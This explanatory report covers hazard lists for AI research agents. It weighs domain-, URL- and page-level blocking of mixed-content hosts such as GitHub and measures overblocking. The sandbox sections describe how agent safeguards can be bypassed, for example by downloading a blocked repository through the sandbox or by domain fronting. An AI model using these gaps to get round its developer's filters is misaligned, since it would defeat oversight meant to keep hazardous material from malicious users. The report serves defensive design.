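# Overblocking when whole mixed-content sites are put on hazard lists for AI research agents

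## Mixed-content hosts and the levels at which they can be listed

A scientific agent is an AI system that does research tasks by finding, reading and combining technical sources. Most of what it reads is harmless, but a small part of the open web gives working detail on growing dangerous pathogens, making toxic chemicals or breaking into computer systems. An agent that finds and combines this material could help a malicious user. One safeguard is a hazard list of web sources that the agent's tools refuse to return because they carry dangerous technical content.

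A mixed-content host is a site where many people publish and where most of the material is harmless but some is hazardous. Examples are GitHub, where programmers share code; Wikipedia; preprint servers such as arXiv, which post scientific papers before peer review; patent databases; and file-sharing services. These hosts are harder to list than sites that hold only dangerous material, because an entry for the whole host also takes the harmless material away from the agent, while an entry for part of it leaves the rest open, including hazardous items that nobody has found yet.

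Web access helps AI agents with research that can be hazardous. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report on an agent that does multi-step research online, gives results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used the questions to gauge the risk of biological misuse, and it attributed the gain from browsing to useful information the model found online. A vaccine researcher would presumably want the same gain.

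### One hazardous repository on an invented code host

Suppose a code host named Codeyard, at the invented address `codeyard.example`, holds 50,000 repositories (a repository is the folder in which a project keeps its files). Each repository has 20 pages, which makes a million pages in all. The user `mbrandt` has five of these repositories. One of the five, `toxin-notes`, is hazardous because three of its pages give instructions for producing a toxin. Its other 17 pages are a licence, a reading list, plotting scripts and the like. Everything else on Codeyard is harmless.

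A hazard list can deal with this repository at three levels. A domain-level entry covers every page on a host name, usually including its subdomains. A URL-level entry names a path within a host, such as one account, repository or folder. A page-level entry covers one document, identified by its exact address, an identifier such as a preprint number, or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents and that changes when the contents change.

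| Entry on the hazard list | Pages withheld | Harmless pages among them | A later copy under another Codeyard account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level: all of Codeyard | 1,000,000 | 999,997 | Withheld |
| URL-level: the account `mbrandt` | 100 | 97 | Let through |
| URL-level: the repository `toxin-notes` | 20 | 17 | Let through |
| Page-level: three exact addresses | 3 | 0 | Let through |
| Page-level: three fingerprints | 3 | 0 | Withheld if nobody has edited the files |

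Overblocking, counted in the third column, means withholding harmless material because it shares a listed unit with hazardous material. Underblocking means letting hazardous material through because no entry or test covers it; the last column describes how this happens. Code hosts generally let any user copy a public repository to a new account with a click or two, so an entry that depends on the account name can go out of date within a day.

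The million harmless pages in the table overstate the practical loss from the domain-level entry, because an agent loses only the ones it would have requested. An agent working on toxins would request rather different Codeyard pages from one working on payroll software. The number of harmless pages on a host is therefore an upper bound on the loss, and sometimes a very loose one.

Page screening uses keywords, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or a language model to check each document's text, without a hazard list. It could catch an edited copy of `toxin-notes`, on Codeyard or anywhere else, before anyone had found it. It also blocks some harmless pages and misses some hazardous ones, and its usefulness depends on how many.

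### Host names, subdomains and paths

Filters differ in which part of a web address they use. A page of the hazardous repository might have the address `files.codeyard.example/mbrandt/toxin-notes/protocol.md?version=3`. Everything before the first slash is the host name. Host names become more general from left to right, so `files.codeyard.example` is a subdomain of `codeyard.example`. The path after the first slash gives the account, the repository and the file. The query after the question mark passes extra instructions to the server, here a request for the third version of the file.

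Blocklist entries usually follow this structure. In the *URL Blocklist filter format* of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, a bare domain blocks that domain and every subdomain, a domain with a leading dot blocks only that exact host, and a domain with a path blocks every address whose path begins with the same characters. An entry for `/mbrandt` would therefore also block the pages of an unrelated user called `mbrandtson`.

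A larger difficulty is that one document often has several addresses, as on GitHub. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for companies that install the research application Claude Science, lists GitHub's main domain, all its subdomains and a separate domain for user content, because the application needs them to download tools from GitHub. It also lists two GitHub subdomains from which the application fetches repository contents. A hazard-list entry for GitHub's main domain would cover these two subdomains but miss the separate domain. A URL-level entry for one repository's path on the main domain would miss the subdomains too, although the same files are available there.

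A preprint has a landing page, a PDF and often several revisions, each with its own address, so an entry by preprint number covers more than an entry by exact address. Patent offices in different countries publish the same invention under different numbers. Many file-sharing links consist of a random string that doesn't identify an account or folder, so an entry can cover only the whole service or a single file.

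The large cloud storage services let the name of a customer's storage area, known as a bucket, appear either in the URL path or at the front of the host name. In Claude Science, Anthropic blocks the path form for code that the agent runs and lets users add a bucket by its host name. Anthropic's stated concern is data leaving the organisation, but the distinction makes sense for any filter that works on host names, because such a filter can tell one customer from another only when the host name identifies the customer. If a host gave each user a subdomain, domain-level listing would be nearly as precise as URL-level listing.

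### What an internet provider can read, before and after HTTPS

Many of the best-known cases of overblocking come from countries where internet providers do the blocking, and the providers' position in the network explains why they block so broadly. When a person opens a page over plain HTTP, the older, unencrypted protocol, their computer looks up the host's numeric address, connects to it, and sends a request that contains the host name and path as readable text. The server sends back the page, also as readable text. Because all of these messages cross the provider's network, the provider can compare the page's full address with a list or search the page for keywords, and it can drop one request while passing on the next one to the same site.

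HTTPS encrypts the exchange. The lookup and the connection happen as before. Then the two computers agree on encryption keys, and during this opening step the visitor's computer normally sends the host name unencrypted, because one server may hold many sites and has to know which site's certificate to present. Only after that does the visitor's computer send the path and the query, and by then the connection is encrypted, as is the page that comes back. The provider is left with the host name, the numeric address and the rough size of the traffic. (A newer extension to the protocol can encrypt the host name too, which leaves the provider with less still.)

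*The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship* (2017), from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, tested 2,046 prominent websites from 45 countries. According to Harvard Law School's summary, 40 percent of the sites were available only over an encrypted connection, and the encrypted share of traffic to the whole set rose from 13 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2017. When a site is available only over an encrypted connection, a government has to block the whole site or let everything through, unless the platform agrees to remove the content the government objects to.

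Judged by their own aims as censors, governments have accepted both underblocking and overblocking of mixed-content sites. Saudi Arabia blocked individual Twitter accounts and Wikipedia entries in 2011, but allowed both sites in full after they moved to HTTPS. In June 2017, Egypt blocked all of Medium, a publishing platform popular with activists, making millions of other articles unavailable too.

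### What an agent's search and fetch tools receive

An agent's fetch tool, like a browser, is an endpoint of the encrypted connection. The model gives it the full address of the page, including path and query, so the tool can check the address against a list at all three levels before it contacts any server. If the server responds with a redirect, the tool can check the new address too. The tool decrypts the page when it arrives, so a developer can add a page screen before the text goes to the model.

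Redirects are worth checking because a short link on a harmless site can lead to a listed one. In the Claude Desktop application, Anthropic checks each fetch and redirect target against the organisation's list of permitted hosts before the application sends the request.

A hazard list needs to cover search tools as well as fetch tools, because a search can deliver a page's text along with its address. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result includes the page's address, title, date of last update and encrypted content that the system later decrypts for the model. In the basic version of the tool, every result goes into the model's context, the text that the model works from.

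OpenAI gives developers an optional record of every address the model consulted during a search, which is usually longer than the list of sources the model cites. A developer could use the record to see which hosts a domain-level entry would have blocked, or which hazardous pages got through. OpenAI's search tool can also answer from stored copies of pages. In that mode the tool fetches nothing live from the site, so a filter on the developer's own network would have nothing to block, and only the search tool can apply the list.

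### What a network filter around a code sandbox receives

Many scientific agents also write and run programs, usually inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the programs can access. These programs can download things without using the fetch tool. If the sandbox allows network access, the developer commonly sends the traffic through a proxy, which passes on permitted connections and refuses the others.

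The proxy is in much the same position as an internet provider. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, states that the built-in proxy decides by the requested host name and does not open encrypted traffic. Suppose a developer has put the repository `toxin-notes` on the fetch tool's hazard list but has allowed Codeyard in the sandbox so that the agent can install software. The fetch tool refuses the repository, but a single download command in the sandbox can still retrieve it, because the proxy receives only the name `codeyard.example`, which it permits.

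The fetch tool and the sandbox can also have separate lists. In a later edition of the Claude Code manual, Anthropic explains that the web tools run outside the sandbox and that the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit them. A developer who wants one hazard list for both has to enter it twice.

Anthropic warns that domain fronting may get around filters that rely on the host name. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host in the unencrypted opening step of a connection, then asks for a different host inside the encrypted request. This works when one company's servers carry both hosts.

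Unlike an internet provider, though, the owner of a sandbox controls the machine inside it, and can install a certificate that makes its programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy then decrypts each request, reads the path, and encrypts the request again before sending it on. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* offers path filtering this way, under the name "SSL Bump", and Anthropic lets users replace the proxy's rules with their own. The drawbacks are that the proxy handles all traffic unencrypted, including passwords, and that some programs reject the substitute certificate.

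Decrypting the traffic restores URL-level listing more fully than page-level listing. When a program copies a repository with Git, the request URL identifies the repository, and the files arrive together in one compressed bundle. A proxy can therefore block the whole `toxin-notes` repository by its path, but to withhold only three of its 20 files, it would have to unpack the bundle and rebuild it.

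OpenAI's deep research agent avoided the problem at launch because its Python sandbox had no internet connection. This is a simple solution, but it means the agent can use only software packages and datasets that OpenAI supplied in advance or the user uploaded. So the limit that pushes providers into blocking whole sites does not apply to a fetch tool, but it can apply in a sandbox unless the developer inspects the contents of the traffic or cuts the connection.

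### The filter settings in current products

Current products make less use of the fetch tool's position than they could. Anthropic's *Server tools*, which sets out the rules for developers who build on the Claude models, defines an entry as a domain, including its subdomains, with an optional path. The search tool honours the path, but "an entry that includes a path never matches a web fetch URL." If a developer put `codeyard.example/mbrandt/toxin-notes` on the blocked list of both tools, the repository would disappear from search results, but the fetch tool could still open it. To stop the fetch tool, the developer would have to block all of Codeyard. This is a choice in the product, not a requirement of how fetch tools work, and Anthropic could presumably change it.

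A request to these tools can include a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked domains, but not both. It therefore can't block a mixed-content host while making exceptions for well-known accounts. An allowed list with paths could admit those accounts in search, but it would exclude every other site.

OpenAI's current search tool accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, including their subdomains, and its documentation describes no way to enter a path. The sample code blocks all of Wikipedia for a question about a diabetes drug. This is probably because of source quality, and the block is redundant, since the same sample allows only five health sites, which according to the documentation would exclude Wikipedia anyway. Still, the sample shows how easily a developer can block a whole site when there is no documented way to block individual pages.

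Amazon Web Services (AWS) added filters to its agent search tool in August 2026. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes lists of domains to include and to exclude, with up to 100 domains in each. The agent passes these lists with each search, so they can help it find better sources, but they are no safeguard against the agent, which can leave them out. The announcement's new control for administrators is an allowlist, which limits the tool to the listed sites.

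A cap of 100 entries also favours listing whole domains, because 100 is a fair number of hosts but very few repositories. Anthropic gives no figure for its search tool, but it lists an error for requests that are too large, typically because of a long domain list.

Filters may also let blocked domains through. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test searches, about 6 percent. This is one person's unconfirmed report, and OpenAI may have since fixed any fault, but it is a reason to test a hazard list after installing it.

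Some products for coding agents filter by path as well as by domain. The firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent accepts either a domain or a full address with a path, and an address entry allows only that path and anything beneath it. Rules in Coder's competing agent firewall combine a domain, a path and a request type, according to its *Rules engine documentation*. Both products show that URL-level control of an agent's own programs is feasible. However, GitHub's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command line. It does not cover programs that connect the agent to extra tools, and GitHub advises customers not to treat it as a complete security measure.

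| Filter | Finest entry it accepts | Limit that matters for a hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude search tool | Domain with a path | Allowed or blocked list, never both |
| Claude fetch tool | Domain | Entries with a path never match |
| OpenAI search tool | Domain | 100 blocked domains |
| AWS agent search tool | Domain | The agent supplies the list with each search |
| Claude Code sandbox, built-in proxy | Host name | Encrypted traffic stays closed |
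| GitHub Copilot firewall | Address with a path | Covers only command-line processes |
| GitHub Agentic Workflow Firewall | Domain, or a path with SSL Bump | Paths require opening the traffic |
| Coder agent firewall | Domain with a path | Paid product |

Developers built most of these network filters to stop agents from leaking data, and that aim shapes how the filters treat code hosts. Docker makes software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer, and its *Policies* warns that allowing GitHub's domain gives access to any content there, including content from ordinary users. Yet Docker's standard "Balanced" policy allows code hosts. Its sample policy for restricting an agent to package managers, the services from which programs install software, also allows GitHub's whole main domain. Agents that build software need GitHub so often that even strict configurations tend to allow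 it.

### No published hazard list for scientific agents

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a hazard list for a scientific agent, or to have explained how such a list treats a host like GitHub. Two developers have acknowledged using blocklists without giving their contents. OpenAI's system card for deep research lists "Blocklist" as a safeguard for two risks, disallowed content and privacy. OpenAI says the privacy blocklist operates at the system level, but does not disclose whether its entries are sites, pages, search terms or people's names. In the same card, OpenAI mentions work on blocking sites that contain the answers to its own evaluations, which has a different purpose from blocking hazards.

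Before each fetch, the fetch tool in Claude Code checks with Anthropic's servers whether the domain is on Anthropic's blocklist, and it refuses the fetch if the lookup fails. An organisation can switch the lookup off, for instance to avoid sending Anthropic the names of hosts its staff visit. Because the lookup checks only the domain, the list cannot block one repository on a host and allow another. Anthropic does not publish the entries or the reasons for them, and the list may well concern fraud or malicious software more than dangerous science.

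Claude Science comes closest to a public answer, since Anthropic names the hosts that the application's sandbox may reach. The allowlist includes GitHub, arXiv and the biology preprint server bioRxiv as whole hosts. In the earlier edition of the document, individual users could not remove GitHub, because it belongs to the group of sites that supply software. In the later edition, an organisation that manages the list for its staff can turn off each GitHub domain separately. Neither edition includes a setting for a single account or repository.

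The application also has a blocklist that nobody can edit. It covers anonymous file-upload and paste services, tunnelling services, and chat and webhook addresses that accept data from anyone. Several of these are mixed-content hosts, and Anthropic blocks them whole because of what the agent might send there, so the list does not show which hosts Anthropic considers hazardous to read. The list also does not apply to the application's own connections, which search the literature and download open-access papers from any site that has a copy.

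Much of the evidence on overblocking for scientific agents comes by analogy from national blocks, court judgments about them, experiments that take sites away from agents, and tests of text classifiers. National blocks are a fairly good guide to how much harmless material is lost when a whole host is listed, because blocking GitHub cuts off the same material whoever does it. They are a poor guide to what finer listing could achieve, because HTTPS hides paths from an internet provider, while the developer of a fetch tool can see every path and the text as well.

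## What the large hosts hold and how they remove hazardous items

GitHub is the only large mixed-content host with a well-known published count of malicious software, which is one kind of hazardous item. Wikipedia, the preprint servers, the patent databases and the file-sharing services have no comparable figure. The best guide to how much hazardous material they hold is their rules on who may publish, who checks material before it is published, and what happens after a complaint.

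### GitHub's size and upload rules

GitHub had 630 million projects and more than 180 million developers, according to its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2025). Developers were creating over 230 repositories a minute. The project total appears to include private repositories, which an agent cannot open without the owner's permission.

The next edition shows faster growth. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of it, reports more than 225 million developers and 17.9 billion uploads of code in the year to September 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. It also reports that new public repositories mentioning interoperability or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) rose from about 30,000 in 2025 to over 130,000. Most of these are presumably harmless, but anyone keeping a hazard list by hand would have to look through many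 more borderline repositories than a year earlier.

Anyone with a free account can publish on GitHub, and nobody reviews a repository before it appears. One of GitHub's automatic checks scans uploads for passwords and access keys left in code by mistake, and according to @IT it ran 5.8 billion times in the year. GitHub can therefore scan code at this scale before publication, but access keys follow fixed patterns, unlike a dangerous method described in ordinary prose.

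GitHub's rules also allow much that a hazard list might cover. GitHub bans content that directly supports active attacks, such as using the site to deliver malicious programs or to control captured computers. It allows dual-use content, which serves both attackers and defenders, and supports posting it for research into malware and security flaws. The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub may put such content behind a login if people widely abuse it, and removes it only as a last resort. The source code of a working virus can therefore stay on the site within the rules. This doesn't show that an agent's developer should let it through, because GitHub considers whether someone is using the code in an attack, while a hazard list concerns what a malicious user could learn from it.

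### Counts of malware repositories on GitHub

The main count comes from *SourceFinder*, in which Rokon, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out to collect malware source code for security research. GitHub had about 32 million public repositories at the time, too many to download, so they searched it for 137 keywords covering general security terms, types of malware, and names of well-known malicious programs. GitHub returned at most 1,000 results per search. To get past this limit, they repeated each search in seven sort orders, which gave them 97,375 repositories.

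Three computer scientists then labelled random samples by hand, keeping a label only if all three were certain and agreed. Rokon and colleagues used the labelled repositories to build a classifier that works from the title, description, topics, file names and README (the introductory text file). On labelled data it had 89 percent precision and 86 percent recall. It identified 7,504 malware repositories in the collection, or 0.023 percent of the public repositories.

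The true share of malware repositories was probably higher than the classifier's count implies. Of 1,000 repositories drawn at random from the 97,375, the three judges agreed that 313 were malware. If the sample was representative, the collection held about 30,000 malware repositories, four times the classifier's count. The classifier errors that Rokon and colleagues report are too small to explain the gap, but part of it may arise because the final count covered only repositories with source code. Even 30,000 would be less than 0.1 percent of all public repositories.

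A keyword search also misses disguised malware. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe a repository whose README suggested a blockchain application, but whose code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. GitHub deleted the repository after they reported it. This hazard differs from that of readable source code because the danger is to the person or agent that runs the program, and reading it may teach little.

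A later paper, *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024), gives 7,500 malware repositories among more than 28 million public ones, but it takes the count from an earlier study, evidently *SourceFinder*, and compares it with a smaller total, so it is not a second estimate. The paper studies repositories that their owners label as educational. One example contains the source code of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The number of malicious repositories with such a label has grown every year, along with the number of educational ones, so a page screen that relied on the label would miss some malicious repositories.

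All of these figures are old, and malware's share of GitHub repositories could have risen or fallen since. Rokon and colleagues found that new malware repositories were increasing quickly, though their paper gives the rate both as tenfold every four years and as more than threefold. GitHub's total number of repositories also roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. The figures cover only malware, and there is no well-known count of repositories with dangerous biological or chemical methods.

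The most prolific author had created 336 of the malware repositories, so one entry for that account would have covered 4.5 percent of those found. But only 0.2 percent of authors had created more than seven. Listing accounts instead of individual repository URLs would therefore save some work for the most prolific authors and very little for the rest.

### Government requests, abuse and copyright on GitHub

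GitHub requires government takedown requests to come from an official agency, identify the content, and name the law or court order that makes it illegal. GitHub then tells the affected users, lets them appeal, limits the block to the country concerned where it can, and posts the request in a public repository. It describes this as blocking "in the narrowest way we see possible".

An agent's fetch tool normally sends its requests from the developer's servers, so GitHub would treat the agent as a visitor from the country where those servers are. An agent running in the United States could therefore give a user in Russia a page that GitHub withholds from visitors in Russia.

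GitHub receives few government takedown requests. They began in 2014, some of them backed by a national block of the whole site, and GitHub described them as still very uncommon in 2015. GitHub's *2016 Transparency Report* records five from Russia and one from China. According to its *2022 Transparency Report* (2023), GitHub processed 26 takedowns in 2021, which affected 69 projects. In 2022 it received six requests, all from Russia, and took nothing down. Governments also complained six times in 2022 that content broke GitHub's own terms, over misinformation in Australia's case.

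This public record would be of little use to a developer as a ready-made hazard list. It covers content that particular governments consider illegal, which may have nothing to do with dangerous science, and GitHub warns that a posted notice does not mean the content was unlawful.

GitHub takes far more action under its own rules. In 2022 it disabled 4,507 projects for abuse and hid 21,682 accounts, nearly five accounts for every project. It says it disables a single repository when that is enough, but may act on the account when, for example, a user repeats the violation across several repositories. So although GitHub is committed to narrow remedies, it often found it practical to act on the whole account. However, these totals exclude spam, phishing and malware, and malware is the category closest to what a hazard list covers.

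Copyright removals have the largest public record. In 2022 GitHub counted 25,387 projects as taken down over copyright complaints and not restored, less than 0.02 percent of the repositories on the site. Some of these projects are still available, because GitHub often lets the owner remove the disputed part first and counts the project either way. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports 47,228 repositories taken down in 2025 from 2,661 notices. Two months accounted for almost half of them, which TorrentFreak takes as a sign of a few bulk complaints about projects with many copies. GitHub's *Developer policy update* likewise links the year's record number of claims about bypassing copy protection to a few very large takedowns.

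A hazard list would face the same copying, without copyright owners to help find the copies. A film studio has a financial reason to search for every copy of its film, but nobody has a similar reason to look for copies of a toxin protocol. When a host removes an item, copies elsewhere also remain. Rokon and colleagues, for example, downloaded the malware repositories they found in case GitHub deactivated them.

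### Wikipedia's deletion rules

The English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles, and all language editions together have more than 60 million. Anyone can edit most articles, even without an account, and the change usually appears at once. Creating an article directly on the English edition requires an account that is at least four days old and has made ten edits. Others can submit a draft for a volunteer to review. Volunteers also look over new articles after publication, mainly to check sources, copyright and whether the subject is important enough.

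Wikipedia has no general rule against hazardous information, and its policy is not to leave out material merely because readers may object to it. A separate policy that Wikipedia is not an instruction manual probably keeps out more hazardous detail than any safety rule does, although articles on chemicals often outline how manufacturers make them. There is no well-known estimate of the share of articles that a hazard list would cover.

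Administrators can delete an article immediately in clear cases, such as vandalism or copied text. Otherwise an editor proposes deletion, and if anyone objects, the volunteers discuss it for about a week. Editors remove most disputed material through ordinary editing, which leaves the old version in the article's public history. An administrator can hide that version, and a small group of trusted users can hide it even from administrators.

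A URL-level entry for an article's normal path would block the current text but still let the agent read last year's version, because old versions have a different path, with the version number in the query. The entry would also miss translations, because the language editions are on separate subdomains.

### Screening at preprint servers

arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, holds well over 2.5 million papers. bioRxiv and its sister server for medicine, medRxiv, hold a few hundred thousand between them. Authors need an account on all three, and a newcomer to arXiv generally needs an endorsement from an established author in the field. Volunteer moderators at arXiv then check that a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, which is not a check for danger.

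At the biology and medicine servers, staff check each manuscript first, and then someone with scientific training does. They reject plagiarism and material that isn't science, and they look for anything that might endanger public health or biosecurity, including dual-use research such as work that could make a pathogen more harmful. medRxiv asks for more, including evidence of ethical approval, because patients may act on what they read. The check often takes a day or two, much less time than peer review. It should catch a paper that openly describes making a virus more transmissible, but a method that is dangerous only when combined with two other papers would be much harder to catch.

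There is no well-known figure for how many manuscripts the servers refuse on biosecurity grounds, or for what share of the manuscripts they post is hazardous. An author whose manuscript is refused can still post it on GitHub or a personal site.

A paper withdrawn from arXiv or bioRxiv normally gets a new version that says it was withdrawn, but the earlier versions stay available to readers who look for them. Complete removal is rare and usually happens for legal reasons or because of a serious risk.

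### Secrecy orders and patent databases

Espacenet, the European Patent Office's free search service, covers more than 150 million documents from patent offices around the world. Anyone can file an application by paying the fee, and offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, whether or not an examiner has decided the invention deserves a patent. The law requires applicants to explain an invention well enough for a specialist to carry it out, so patents tend to give more practical detail than an encyclopedia, and for some subjects more than a journal article.

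The main safeguard for patents comes before publication. In the United States, defence and other agencies can review applications, and the patent office can then issue a secrecy order, which stops publication and the grant of a patent. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, and the government reviews them annually. Britain and several other countries have similar powers. The European Patent Office can also omit passages contrary to public order or morality when it publishes an application.

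An applicant who withdraws early enough can prevent publication. After publication, the document stays in the databases even if the applicant withdraws, the office refuses the application or a court revokes the patent. Other services will also have copied it. There is no well-known estimate of how many published patents are hazardous. The number of secrecy orders doesn't provide one, because those orders cover documents that never reached the databases.

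### Links and complaints at file-sharing services

File-sharing services such as Google Drive, Dropbox and MEGA are the hardest to measure. They hold billions of files, but most are private, and the services don't publish a directory of the ones that anyone with a link can open. Users can upload files without review, and some smaller services don't require an account. Some operators compare files with fingerprints of known illegal images. Google can stop a user from sharing a file that breaks its rules while leaving the owner's copy in place. MEGA encrypts files on the user's device before upload, so it cannot read them and relies on people reporting links.

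After a complaint, the operator usually disables the link or closes the account, but the uploader can then post the file again under a new link. Outside researchers can't reliably estimate what share of the files is hazardous, because they can sample only links that people have posted elsewhere. An agent also reaches a shared file only when another page or the user supplies the link, so listing the whole host may block few of the agent's requests, even though the host holds an enormous number of files.

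### Counting files and counting requests

A count of files weights every file equally, including those no agent would open. Agents usually find pages by searching, as *SourceFinder* did, so its searches give a rough idea of how much such a count can differ from what agents request.

| Search on GitHub | Repositories returned | Malware, by classifier | Share | Malware in a random sample, by hand |
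|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all public repositories) | About 32 million | At least 7,504 | 0.02% | No sample |
| 137 keywords | 97,375 | 7,504 | 7.7% | 313 of 1,000 |
| 50 keywords | 14,332 | 3,096 | 21.6% | 326 of 1,000 |
| "malware" only | 2,775 | 680 | 24.5% | 186 of 600 |

By the classifier's count, an agent that searched for "malware" would have encountered it about a thousand times as often as one that opened public repositories at random. To calculate how much a whole-host entry overblocks, a developer therefore needs the share of malware among its own agents' requests as the base rate. A rate of 0.02 percent would be far too low for a security agent and perhaps too high for one that writes payroll software.

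The table also shows that even in the search for "malware" alone, the judges did not label most of the sampled repositories malware. Those results presumably include detection tools, analyses and reading lists, which defenders need. Listing the whole host would block more useful pages per task for a security agent than for most other agents, but it would also block more hazardous ones.

Public data on requests are incomplete. Wikipedia publishes the number of views for each article and separates human readers from automated traffic, but an agent may not request the same articles as either group. GitHub shows visitor numbers only to the people who run a repository. Its stars, which users give to projects they like, are public but unreliable. The cryptocurrency-stealing repository had 111, and He and colleagues suspect that at least 109 were fake. A developer's own logs are better evidence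 than these, but few developers are likely to publish them.

Removal records are also unreliable for comparing hosts. bioRxiv may remove few papers for safety reasons because its screeners refused the worst ones before they were posted. GitHub may remove few items because its rules allow dual-use material or because nobody complained. A host with little hazardous material and a host with plenty could therefore have the same low removal count. Because obvious cases are the easiest to refuse, the hazardous papers left on a screened server are likely to be ones that a scientist reading quickly took for ordinary research, and an agent's page screen may well make the same mistake.

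## Calculating when a whole-host entry is worth its cost

A small model can weigh the harmless pages that a domain-level entry takes away against the hazardous pages that a URL list lets through. It needs five inputs:

- *h*, the base rate: the share of an agent's requests to the host that are for hazardous pages
- *H*, the average harm when the agent reaches one hazardous page
- *b*, the average value to the user of one harmless page
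- *s*, the share of harmless needs that other sites can meet
- *c*, the share of hazardous requests that the URL list covers

No developer appears to have published measurements of these inputs for a scientific agent, so the values below are illustrative. *H* and *b* can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one, because only the ratio *H/b* matters. This ratio is the number of harmless pages whose loss would be as bad as reaching one hazardous page.

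### Deriving the break-even formula

A domain-level entry blocks the agent from the whole host. A request is for a harmless page with probability 1 − *h*, and other sites meet the need in a share *s* of those cases. In the rest, the user loses *b*, so the average loss per request is (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)*b*.

The URL list lets every harmless page through. It also lets through the hazardous pages it doesn't cover, which make up *h*(1 − *c*) of all requests, and each of them does harm *H*. The average harm per request is *h*(1 − *c*)*H*. The domain-level entry is better when this harm is greater than the loss, and dividing both amounts by *b* and by *h*(1 − *c*) gives the break-even formula:

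*H/b* > (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*) / (*h*(1 − *c*))

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is for a hazardous page, the URL list covers 80 percent of those, and other sites can meet half of the harmless requests. The threshold is then (0.9999 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.2), or about 25,000. A developer who lists the whole host here is treating access to one hazardous page as worse than the loss of 25,000 harmless ones.

Doctors use the same kind of rule. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, a doctor should treat a patient only if the probability of disease times the benefit of treating a sick person exceeds the probability of health times the loss from treating a healthy one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that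 he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because at 20 percent the odds against cancer are four to one. For the host in the example, the odds against a hazardous page are 9,999 to one. The substitutes on other sites halve that number, and the URL list multiplies it by five because it leaves only a fifth of the hazardous requests for the domain-level entry to stop.

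*H* is hard to estimate because most people who reach a hazardous page do no harm with it. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 hazardous requests comes from someone planning an attack, and that in 1 in 1,000 of those cases the attack succeeds only because of the page. *H* is then a hundred-millionth of the damage from an attack. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, *H* is $100. If it could start a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, *H* is $100,000. With harmless pages worth $1 each, the threshold is $25,000, so under this model the URL list is better for the smaller attack and the domain-level entry is better for the pandemic. These figures are invented, and a developer could defend values of *H* that differ by a factor of a thousand.

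### The effect of each input

| Input changed, others as in the example | Threshold for *H/b* |
|---|---|
| None | 25,000 |
| *h* = 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| *h* = 1 in 100 | 248 |
| *c* = 0 (no useful URL list) | 5,000 |
| *c* = 0.99 | 500,000 |
| *s* = 0 (no substitutes elsewhere) | 50,000 |
| *s* = 0.99 | 500 |

The threshold is equally sensitive to proportional changes in each input. Halving either the base rate or the share of hazardous requests that the list misses doubles the threshold, while halving the share of harmless needs that only this host can meet cuts it in half.

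The base rate matters most because it varies most. In the example, the malware share for all public GitHub repositories (0.02 percent) gives a threshold of about 12,500, while the share for a search for "malware" (about a quarter) gives a threshold of about 8. Coverage and substitution have a comparable effect only when they are close to complete. Improving the URL list from no coverage to 50 percent only doubles the threshold, but going from 80 to 99 percent multiplies it by 20.

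The value of a harmless page probably rises with the base rate, though, because a security agent also needs the harmless tools and analyses on the same host. If *b* is several times higher for a security agent than for other agents, its threshold is not as low as it seems.

The formula also makes the domain-level entry look better than it is, because it assumes that agents can find replacements on other sites for harmless pages but never for hazardous ones. If an agent can find a share *r* of the blocked hazardous pages elsewhere, the threshold rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* and *s* are both one half, the two effects cancel, and the threshold in the example goes back up to about 50,000.

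### One million requests

At the same illustrative base rate, 100 in a million requests are hazardous. Suppose the developer can also use a page screen that has 95 percent recall and withholds 1 percent of harmless pages.

| Method | Hazardous pages stopped | Hazardous pages missed | Harmless pages withheld | Hazardous share of what it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level entry | 100 | 0 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
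| URL list | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Page screen | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The screen's precision is under 1 percent, although both of its error rates look small. There are so many harmless pages that 1 percent of them is about a hundred times as many as the hazardous pages it catches. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, which in the notation used here is:

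precision = (*h* × recall) / (*h* × recall + (1 − *h*) × false-positive rate)

When *h* is very small, false positives make up nearly all of the denominator, so better recall hardly raises precision. Perfect recall would raise the screen's precision from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 8.7 percent. For about half of the withheld pages to be hazardous, the screen could wrongly withhold only 1 in 10,000 harmless pages.

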